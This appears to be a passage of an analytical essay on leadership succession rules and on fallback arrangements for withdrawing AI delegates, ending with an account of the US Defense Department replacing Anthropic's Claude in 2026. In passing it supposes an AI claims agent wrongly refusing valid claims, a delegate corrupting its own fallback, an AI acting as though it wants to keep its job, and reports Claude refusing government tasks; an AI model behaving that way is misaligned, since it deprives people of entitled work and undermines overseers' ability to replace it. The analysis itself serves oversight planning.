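The rarity of successful no-confidence votes is poor evidence that the constructive vote rule works. Germany has had one since 1949, but Britain, where parliament can bring down a government without choosing another, has also had only one since 1945, in 1979. Leaders more often fall because their own party abandons them or a coalition partner leaves, and the rule prevents neither. Israel adopted a full version in 2014 and still held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022, because its parliament could dissolve itself or fail to form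 a government. The rule probably protects a government from defeat in a no-confidence vote, but it is likely to extend the government's total time in office by less than the German record suggests.

### A majority that cannot agree on a replacement

The rule's drawback was visible in Germany in late 2024. Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed on 6 November, leaving him with a minority government. On 16 December he called a confidence vote under Article 68 to bring about an election, and 394 members voted against him. Electing a new chancellor required only 367 votes, but the 394 included members of both the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD, and the Christian Democratic leader, Friedrich Merz, refused to take office with the AfD's help.

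Because nobody could use Article 67, Scholz had a large say over when the confidence vote took place. He first proposed mid-January, then agreed to an earlier date under pressure. He remained chancellor until May 2025, six months after losing his majority. Under an ordinary rule, the opposition could have defeated him in November. But Germany would then have had a caretaker government for much of the same period, so the constructive vote mainly affected who controlled the timing.

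A board is in a similar position when its directors all think the chief executive should go but disagree about who should come next. In most companies, a majority can still dismiss the chief executive and appoint an interim one. A board that adopted the German rule would give up that option, and the chief executive would have a reason to keep the directors divided.

### Deputies and acting officials

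When a deputy takes over automatically, those removing a leader do not need to agree on a successor. Under the American constitution, the vice-president becomes president as soon as the president dies, resigns or is removed by Congress. Congress does not vote on the successor, and the vice-president serves for the rest of the term.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 provides temporary replacements for most other posts that require the Senate's approval. When the holder "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, the first assistant, usually the principal deputy, becomes the acting official. The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the previous year. An acting official can normally serve for 210 days, or 300 at the start of a new administration, and stay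 longer while the Senate considers a nominee.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act applies when an official dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable to perform" the job, but it does not mention dismissal. Senators said during the debate that the phrase covers officials who are fired, but lawyers still disagree. The question arose in March 2018, when President Trump replaced David Shulkin, the secretary of veterans affairs. The White House said that Shulkin had resigned, and Shulkin said that he had not. Trump passed over the deputy secretary and chose Robert Wilkie, a Defense Department official, to act in his place. Trump could choose among several successors immediately, without first asking the Senate to approve any of them for the job.

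### Whether acting officials weaken oversight

A president who can easily appoint acting officials loses less by delaying a nomination. In January 2019 Trump said he liked having acting officials because it "gives me more flexibility". In *Control without Confirmation*, Christina Kinane (2021) studied data on fifteen government departments from the Carter to the Obama administrations. She concluded that presidents deliberately leave some posts empty and fill others with temporary appointees to suit their policy aims, and do not simply wait for a slow Senate.

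This evidence supports the claim that acting appointments make presidents more willing to do without confirmed officials, but it does not measure the effect of making acting appointments easier. The same law applies to most posts at once, so researchers have no good comparison group. The Senate has also become slower to confirm nominees, which would produce more acting officials even under a president who disliked using them.

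The main drawback is that the Senate loses its chance to question a candidate and extract promises before the person takes charge. Acting officials may also be easier to replace. The Defense Department had no confirmed inspector general, its internal watchdog, from January 2016 until late 2022. In March 2020, fellow inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, who was filling the post in an acting capacity, to lead the oversight of pandemic relief spending. About a week later Trump named somebody else as acting inspector general, which made Fine ineligible to lead that oversight. Trump would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing a confirmed inspector general. In 2022 Congress narrowed the range of people a president can name as acting inspector general.

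Some acting officials do the job well. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell points out in *Actings* (2020) that many are experienced civil servants who keep an agency working. The risk to oversight is greatest when the president can choose the acting official freely and has no strong reason to nominate a permanent official.

### Whether an unappealing deputy protects a leader

If the deputy takes over automatically, the people deciding whether to remove a leader must compare the leader with that one person. A deputy they dislike might therefore make them less likely to remove the leader. In the formula for the invented company, such a deputy lowers S, the value under a successor.

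The classic example is the impeachment trial of President Andrew Johnson in 1868. Johnson had no vice-president, so the next in line was Benjamin Wade, the Senate's presiding officer, whose radical views alarmed moderates in his own party. The Senate fell one vote short of convicting Johnson. Historians often cite dislike of Wade as a reason, but some senators also doubted the legal case, and Johnson had less than a year left in office. With so narrow a margin, almost any of these reasons could have decided the result.

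Richard Nixon's resignation seems to show the reverse. His unpopular vice-president, Spiro Agnew, resigned in October 1973, and Congress approved the well-liked Gerald Ford to replace him. Nixon resigned the following August. Ford may have made Nixon's resignation easier to accept, but the tape recordings that implicated Nixon in the Watergate cover-up were a much bigger reason for it.

These cases make the claim plausible but don't show how often it is true. The closest systematic evidence is Mobbs's finding about talented insiders, which comes from companies and has problems establishing cause and effect. The Vacancies Act should reduce the protection, because a president who dislikes the first assistant can choose someone else. Where the leader picks the deputy and the law leaves no alternative, the leader has the same reason as a ruler facing the crown-prince problem to prefer a weak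 deputy.

### A plan without a named successor

A regulator can instead require preparation and leave the choice of successor open. The National Credit Union Administration supervises American credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. Its final rule, *Succession Planning* (2024), has required the board of every federally insured credit union to approve a written succession plan since 1 January 2026.

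eCFR's *General authorities and duties of Federal credit union directors* requires a credit union's succession plan to cover directors, senior managers and anyone else the board considers critical. For each post, the plan must give the date of any expected vacancy, if known, and explain how the credit union will recruit candidates and fill the post permanently. It does not have to name anybody. The board must review the plan at least every 24 months. eCFR's *Succession planning* extends these requirements to state-chartered credit unions, except where they conflict with state rules.

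NCUA's rule is stronger than the New York Stock Exchange's, which mainly requires disclosure. Examiners read the plans in confidence and can act on a missing or inadequate one, whereas under NCUA's earlier guidance they generally could not. But the final rule only encourages credit unions to plan for unexpected and temporary vacancies, which the proposed version would have required. This leaves a large gap, because a board can comply without deciding who would take charge the day after a dismissal.

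NCUA adopted the rule partly to prevent credit unions from merging because nobody could take over. Its 2014 analysis found that poor succession planning was a primary or secondary cause of 32% of mergers between 2003 and 2012. Critics cited a later NCUA study, in which an inability to find officials was the main cause of under 3% of mergers from 2017 to 2021. NCUA replied that a credit union may plan well and still fail to attract candidates, so the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure also includes secondary causes. Neither figure measures how many mergers a plan would have prevented, especially since weak finances contributed to 78% of the mergers in the earlier study.

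The planning requirement was still in force in late 2026, and NCUA's *Project Overview*, which lists the agency's deregulation measures, included no proposal to remove it. However, NCUA's *Post-Election Training for New Board Members* (2026) proposes to delete the paragraph that requires new directors to become familiar with the succession plan within six months. The proposal discusses only the financial training required by the same paragraph, so removing the succession duty may be an oversight.

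President Trump dismissed two of the NCUA's three board members, leaving only Kyle Hauptman, whose term expired in August 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Nominates John Crews To Serve On NCUA Board* explains that the law let Hauptman stay until a successor qualified. The agency still briefly had no board members before Crews took office in August 2026, according to Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*. A right to stay on prevents a vacancy only if the person uses it, and the Vacancies Act does not provide acting members for boards of this kind.

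### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Ease of removal | Length of vacancy | Successor's legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive vote | Hard, because a majority must agree on one candidate | None | Strong in parliament, though voters may object |
| Automatic deputy or acting official | Easy, unless the deputy is unacceptable | None at first, but a permanent appointment may take years | High for an elected vice-president, weaker for an acting official |
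| Required plan without a name | Little changed | Shorter if the plan works, with no guarantee | Depends on whom the board later chooses |

A company board could adopt a version of the constructive vote by agreeing not to dismiss a chief executive before choosing a permanent successor. At the invented company, this would remove the 26-week gap and leave the owners with $1,040 million, even with a 30% chance that the appointment failed. Dismissing first would leave them with $962 million. But the directors would have to search for months without the incumbent finding out, and a divided board might never finish.

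A milder rule would require every dismissal resolution to name an interim who had already accepted the post. Directors could then dismiss a leader even if they disagreed about the permanent successor. OpenAI's board would have formally met this requirement, so the rule would work better if it required a committed successor and not just a named one.

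## What a fallback for an AI delegate consists of

A board that secures an interim chief executive before dismissing the current one knows who will be in charge the next morning. An organisation that hands work to an AI delegate also needs to know who or what would take over. An AI delegate is an AI system with authority to decide or act for a person or organisation, for example by settling insurance claims or changing software. An insurer can usually take that authority away within minutes, but its customers will keep making claims.

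Fallback capacity means the people, systems and permissions that an organisation keeps available to take over a delegate's work. Takeover time is the time between withdrawing the delegate's authority and the fallback doing the work at an acceptable level. Studies of chief executives can suggest what to look for in a fallback, but they don't show how well one would work. Medicine, outsourcing and engineering provide more relevant evidence.

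### What revocation involves

Revocation means withdrawing the delegate's permissions while the work continues. An insurer might revoke an agent's authority because the agent has started refusing valid claims, its developer has gone out of business, or someone has hacked it.

The insurer begins by cancelling the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it open files and send payments. The agent may have passed keys to other programs, so staff need a list of every key and what it opens. They then look for claims the agent left half finished. If they can't tell whether a payment went out, the insurer may pay twice or not at all. Finally, they send new claims to the fallback and tell banks and repair firms whose instructions to accept. A board similarly changes the bank signatories after dismissing a leader, but it usually has far fewer permissions to cancel.

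If the insurer withdrew the agent because of errors, somebody also has to recheck its past decisions, so the fallback starts with more work than the agent had.

### Possible successors

The table compares five kinds of fallback for office work such as claims. The entries are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Fallback | Takeover time | Quality | Cost of keeping it ready | Faults shared with the delegate |
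|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same system | Minutes to hours, if the developer still offers it | Slightly lower | Low | Many, because the developer and much of the training are the same |
| Another developer's system | Hours if already connected, otherwise weeks or months | Similar, after adjustment | Moderate | Some, such as the same cloud provider or faulty data |
| Trained staff | Same day for a few cases, months for all of them | High on difficult cases, if they are in practice | High | Few |
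| Simpler software with fixed rules | Minutes | Good on routine cases only | Low | Few |
| Reduced service | Immediate | Low | Very low | Hardly any |

An earlier version of the system is the obvious fallback when an update has caused the problem. It is useless if the developer's whole service has stopped, and dangerous if it already had the fault. Another developer's system protects against both, but less completely than it appears to, because developers train their systems on much of the same text, and two systems may misread the same unusual claim in the same way.

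Simpler software could pay small claims that have complete documents and leave the rest for people. If the insurer ran a reduced service, it might deal first with customers who have lost their homes, make part payments to others and ask everyone else to wait. Legal deadlines limit how long it can run a reduced service.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, describes similar choices for outsourced work in *SS2/21*. A firm can bring the work back in-house, move it to another provider or find another workable method. The PRA does not rank the equivalent options for cloud services, because the best one depends on the firm's size, the importance of the service and the cost. An insurer could also use several fallbacks in turn, with a reduced service on the first day, a standby system within the week and more staff over the following months.

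### Where the comparison with executives fails

A board can't see how a successor would run the company while the incumbent is still running it, but an insurer can test a standby for its AI agent by giving both systems the same claims, letting only the agent's answers take effect, and comparing the two sets of answers. Engineers call this shadow running. The insurer can do it for months, with as many copies of the standby as its contract and computers allow. Unlike a human successor, the standby can't be hired away by a competitor, although its developer may withdraw it from sale.

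Losing an AI delegate can also be much more disruptive than losing an executive. When a board dismisses a chief executive, the other employees usually keep working. But a thousand agents that depend on one model and one developer's account can all stop at once. Withdrawing them is more like losing a whole department than losing its manager, so an interim manager would have no staff to do the work.

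The argument that a ready successor makes an incumbent behave better does not automatically apply to AI delegates either. It assumes that the incumbent wants to keep the job and understands what would lead to dismissal. Evidence about executives can't show whether a particular AI system behaves as though it wants to keep its job.

### Six tests of readiness

Competence is the easiest quality to test. Staff give the fallback recent claims, including difficult ones, and compare its decisions with answers that experienced people have checked. They shouldn't use the delegate's decisions as the standard, because a fallback that repeated the delegate's mistakes would get full marks.

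The fallback also needs the open files, the current claims rules and an up-to-date record of what the delegate has promised customers. If the only explanation for a delayed payment is in the delegate's working memory, the insurer loses that explanation when it switches the delegate off.

Access and authority are a separate test from competence, because a competent fallback may still be unable to act. Its accounts must work, its payment limits must be high enough, and a named person must have the power to order the switch, even at a weekend. Capacity is the number of cases the fallback can handle each week, including a bad week such as the one after a storm.

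To test whether the fallback is independent, staff ask what would still work if the delegate, its developer and its cloud provider all became unavailable at once. They also check whether the delegate can change the fallback, because a delegate that maintains the fallback's software could pass on its own fault. If the insurer no longer trusts the delegate, it can't rely on anything the delegate has recently changed. Boards have a loosely similar problem when they let the incumbent train successors.

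The last test is a rehearsed switch, in which staff withdraw the delegate's permissions and time how long the fallback takes to perform acceptably. A fallback that fails any of the six tests is not ready. A written continuity plan doesn't show that a fallback would pass any of them, just as a published succession plan doesn't show that a company has a successor.

### A backlog of claims

In this invented example, an agent settles all 10,000 claims that an insurer receives each week. If the insurer withdraws the agent, its staff can settle 1,500 claims in the first week, and that capacity grows by 1,000 each week as colleagues return from other work and get back into practice. The insurer can tolerate a backlog of 20,000 claims. It may also have a standby system that can settle 7,000 a week.

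| End of week | Claims staff settle that week | Backlog with staff alone | Backlog with staff and standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 22,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 28,000 | 0 |
| 9 | 9,500 | 40,500 | 0 |

If staff work alone, the backlog passes the limit in the third week. They can't keep up with new claims until the tenth week, and by then the backlog has peaked at 40,500. With the standby, it never exceeds 2,000.

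If the standby settles X claims a week, the backlog after n weeks is

n × (8,500 − X) − 500 × n × (n − 1)

for as long as a backlog remains. The formula shows that a much smaller standby would do. With X at 2,700, the backlog peaks at 19,800 in the sixth week, just inside the limit. The fallback therefore needs to replace only about 27% of the agent's work at first, provided that staff capacity really does grow as planned. Simple software that paid the easiest quarter or so of claims might be enough.

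The standby must also start soon enough, though the insurer can tolerate some delay. If the 7,000-claim standby starts two weeks late, the backlog peaks at 16,000. If it starts three weeks late, the backlog has already passed the limit. A standby that takes a month to connect would therefore fail here, even with ample capacity.

Rechecking old decisions uses up the margin quickly. If the agent had wrongly refused claims and the insurer had to reopen 5,000 of them on the first day, the backlog would peak at 7,000 with the large standby, which would still be manageable, but would rise to 24,800 with the small one.

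### How readiness decays

A fallback that passes all six tests can fail several of them within a year, even if nobody decides to weaken it. Experienced staff leave, and the insurer has little reason to replace people whose work the agent does. Engineers update the agent's instructions when the claims rules change but forget to update the standby's. Accounts expire, and developers retire old versions.

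These losses add up. Suppose the standby can't read a new claims form, and its capacity falls from 7,000 to 3,000. That alone would raise the peak backlog to 18,000, which is still tolerable. Suppose instead that the standby keeps its full capacity, but staff can settle only 500 claims in the first week and only 500 more each week after that. The backlog would then peak at 7,500. If both things happen, it reaches 23,000 in the fourth week. Managers who checked the staff and the standby separately might think they were still safe.

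The work can also outgrow a fallback that has not deteriorated. The insurer may sell more policies because the agent is cheap. If claims rose to 15,000 a week, even the original staff and the full standby together would pass the limit in the fifth week.

Dependence can grow fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and sells Claude, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since engineers still decide what to build and may check what Claude writes.

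The figure suggests a problem of capacity, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers have lost any skill. People who write less than a fifth of the code would have to write more than five times as much to maintain output without an AI system. They would more likely accept lower output for a while, which is a form of reduced service. An organisation that reviewed its fallback only once a year could miss much of a change this fast.

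### Whether people lose skill when AI helps them

Trained staff share few faults with an AI system and can handle difficult cases that simpler software can't, so it matters whether they stay competent while using the AI. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

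*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The system marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

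The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This 6-point drop has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen and looked less carefully without them. But Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the centres went from 795 examinations to 1,382, counting those with AI, and that busier doctors may miss more. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit was another possibility.

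Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The falls were also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

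Another figure in the study makes loss of skill less convincing as the full explanation. In the later months, doctors using the AI detected adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. The difference is small enough to be chance. Still, if the tool helps doctors, as most trials suggest, one would expect a higher rate than before, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

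A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Three of them improved and three got worse. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last stage.

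By a rough calculation from the published odds ratios, the trial's margin of error allows for a fall of about 5 points in the experienced doctors' rate, nearly as much as in Poland. The trial also relied on the estimated size of growths instead of waiting for laboratory results.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any effect may fade once people have to manage alone. If so, staff who take over from an AI system might do worst in the first weeks, when mistakes would hurt the invented insurer most. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the question is far from settled.

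Doctors in both countries kept doing colonoscopies throughout, and the AI only drew their attention to things. Claims staff whose agent does everything get no practice, so they could lose more skill than either study suggests. An insurer can find out by testing how well its staff settle claims unaided before it delegates the work, and retesting them every few months.

### Why untested standbys fail

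A standby can have a dead battery or an expired password for a year without anyone noticing, because it isn't in daily use, where a fault would make something go wrong. Engineers estimate the chance that a standby has a hidden fault at any given moment as roughly λ × T / 2, where λ is the rate at which faults appear and T is the time between tests. If faults appear in 2% of standbys each month, monthly tests leave a 1% chance and yearly tests leave about 12%. The estimate assumes that each test finds all faults and that somebody repairs them immediately.

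Nuclear power plants have measured this kind of failure for decades. They keep diesel generators to run cooling pumps if the outside electricity supply fails. American operators typically start each generator every month and run it under load for at least an hour, with a 24-hour run every 18 to 24 months. According to industry averages the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007, a generator fails to start about 0.5% of the time. It has a further 0.3% chance of failing in the first hour and a little under 0.1% in each hour after that.

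Over a 24-hour emergency, these rates add up to a 2% to 3% chance of failure. Most of that risk comes after the first hour, so a test that only started the engine would miss it. Shadow running has a similar limitation. It shows that a standby system makes the right decisions, but not that it can send 7,000 payments a week or that the bank will accept them.

Testing each standby on its own also misses faults that standbys share. Two generators that each fail 3% of the time would both fail in fewer than one emergency in a thousand if their faults were unrelated. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the emergency generators started after an earthquake cut the outside supply. The tsunami then disabled all but one of the running generators. Monthly test starts could not have revealed that the same flood would reach nearly all of them. An AI delegate and its standby might similarly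 depend on the same cloud provider or login system.

Tests can also do harm. In 1984 the American regulator encouraged plants to reduce the number of fast starts from cold, because these starts were wearing out the engines. Rehearsing a switch takes staff time and may confuse some customers. The PRA tells firms to manage the risks of testing, such as data theft.

The invented insurer could limit these costs by rehearsing for one working day each quarter. About 2,000 claims arrive in a day. The staff and standby could settle about 1,700, and the agent could clear the other 300 the next morning. The insurer would also need an occasional longer exercise, because a day is too short to test whether staff capacity grows by 1,000 a week.

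### What the law already requires

Financial companies have the most explicit duties. Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022) has applied to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025. It covers technology services that support critical or important functions. A company must be able to end a contract for such a service without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service to clients. It needs a documented exit plan that it tests sufficiently and reviews periodically. It must also identify alternatives in advance and plan how to move the service and its data.

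British supervisors distinguish a planned exit, which a firm chooses for commercial or strategic reasons, from a "stressed exit", such as one after the provider's failure or insolvency. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a plan for both in every material outsourcing arrangement. Firms should start on the plan before they hand over the work, while they can still choose a provider with the exit in mind. They should decide which warning signs would trigger an exit, estimate its cost, staffing and duration, and test the plan as far as they reasonably can.

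In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for coping if the companies that administered their policies failed, a situation close to the claims example. The better plans named the people responsible and estimated how many extra staff the insurer would need, where they would work and how long the change would take. Some insurers had also tested their main assumptions.

Several of the usual remedies suit human contractors better than AI. An insurer that takes work back from a contractor may be able to take on the contractor's employees too, but an AI agent has no claims staff to transfer. Some contracts give the client step-in rights, which let it take control of the provider's operation. The PRA notes that these are difficult to use where a provider shares its services among clients, as AI developers generally do. Firms can also arrange to keep using a service temporarily after the contract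 ends. That helps if the developer is bankrupt, but not if the insurer no longer trusts the agent.

The EU's AI Act covers some systems outside finance, but it deals more with stopping a system than with replacing it. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants. Under the European Commission's *article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state". They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they must also understand what the system can and can't do.

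Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require them. A developer could therefore satisfy both articles with a reliable stop button, even if its customer had nobody to do the work once the system was stopped.

Neither article applies yet. Under a July 2026 EU amendment, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The invented insurer's agent may not be covered, because the Act's list includes pricing life and health insurance but does not mention settling claims.

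An insurer that runs an AI model on its own computers may have no outside contract to exit. It would still have general duties to keep important services going, but the detailed rules on exit plans would give it less guidance.

### Whether a standby cancels the savings

An insurer delegates claims to an AI agent to save money, but keeping a second system and a team of trained staff costs money. If the insurer has to keep everything it needs to do the work without the agent, it might as well not have the agent.

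Cost is a good argument against keeping a full standby of human staff. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a week, and each claim costs $20 when staff settle it and $2 when the AI agent does. The agent saves the insurer $180,000 a week. Keeping enough idle staff to take over all the claims at once would cost $200,000 a week, so the insurer would lose money by delegating.

But the insurer in the backlog example needed much less than that. It could pay staff to recheck 1,500 of the agent's claims by hand every week, which costs $30,000 and keeps them in practice. If the standby system costs another $10,000 a week to maintain and test on a sample of claims, the whole fallback costs $40,000 a week, and the insurer keeps $140,000, or 78%, of its weekly saving.

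The fallback could still be a poor bargain, since it costs about $2.1 million a year. If the insurer has a one-in-ten chance each year of needing to withdraw the agent, the fallback would have to prevent about $21 million of losses per withdrawal to pay for itself. Delayed claims might not cost that much. However, the weekly rechecks also catch the agent's mistakes, so a careful insurer might pay for them anyway. Readiness would then add only the standby's $520,000 a year, and the fallback would have to prevent only $5.2 million of losses per withdrawal. Like a successor to a chief executive, a ready fallback also lets the insurer act on early doubts instead of waiting for a disaster.

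An insurer that doesn't want a standby system could delegate less. If its staff kept settling 4,200 claims a week and the agent settled the other 5,800, the staff alone could keep the backlog within the limit after the agent was withdrawn, with the backlog peaking at 19,800 claims. Under this split, the agent would save about $104,000 a week, 58% of the original saving.

Some work cannot wait. An agent that blocks fraudulent card payments has to decide within seconds, so its fallback must work at full capacity immediately, which only software can do. By contrast, a company whose agent summarizes internal meetings can do without the summaries for a month, so it has no reason to pay for a standby.

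## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

In 2026 the US Defense Department took seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier, but it had depended on one model for classified work. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in one day in August 2025, when a newer model was already running. The next day it promised to bring GPT-4o back because users had objected.

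### The order to remove Claude

The American military had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in classified government work, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Analysts used Claude mainly to sort large amounts of information. Many used it through Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. They fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to look for possible targets. As far as these accounts show, Claude advised people who then made the decisions, so it had less authority than the invented insurer's agent.

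The department and Anthropic disagreed over who should set the limits on Claude's use. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier restrict military operations. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described these as limits on broad areas of use, not on operational decisions. He also thought current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

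In a post on 27 February 2026, quoted by WFMD, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies "like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

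Claude was by then part of many military systems, and stopping its use immediately would have removed it at the start of a war. The department was removing Anthropic, but the company offered to help with the handover. It would keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, so that forces in combat would not lose them.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, sent detailed instructions on 6 March. They covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work, CBS News reports. A unit could apply to keep Claude for longer, but only for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The unit also had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

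### Seven months to replace it

xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems four days before Trump's order, and OpenAI announced a deal of its own on the day of the order. But a contract did not give analysts a working replacement. People familiar with the dispute had predicted that the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the models and check that the new ones behaved as expected. The department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

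Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California had blocked one of the government's designations a week earlier, which may explain both changes.

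Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that Michael considered it a mistake to have relied on one model, regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the first deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

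The accounts of those last months conflict. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, most of them anonymous, said that staff were still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, including through Maven and for operations against Iran. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have had interests of their own. Perhaps the main Maven functions moved early and some users kept Claude, but that is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that all the work had moved.

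The department kept Claude running while it prepared the replacements, so the 220 days are not strictly a takeover time, which is the wait for a working replacement after a system is switched off. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were "not just plug and play".

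Some of the delay was deliberate rather than technical. Parameter, summarising press reports, describes contractors who put off the change and an agency official who expected a settlement and so planned to wait. The administration had given people some reason to expect one. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban on 3 September after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. A department determined to finish quickly could probably have done so in less than 220 days, though perhaps not without disrupting operations.

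Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, told Fortune in March that it expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single model supplier. The company had a strong incentive to reassure its biggest customer, but its forecast fits Michael's later diagnosis, since an organisation that already uses several models can move work between them without first getting a new supplier approved.

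The Defense Department kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement, even though it had called the system a national-security risk. Boards seldom keep a dismissed chief executive in charge while they look for a successor. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed obtaining Anthropic's technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Either officials thought Claude was less dangerous than the label implied, or they thought going without it was worse. On either reading, Claude stayed in use because the department had no replacement.

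### What the courts decided

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of reasons "slim". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to answer beforehand. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims.

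The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the second designation and refused on 8 April to suspend it during the case. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtained AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

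The two courts also disagreed about the danger. The government had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access, and the government dropped the argument in Washington. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

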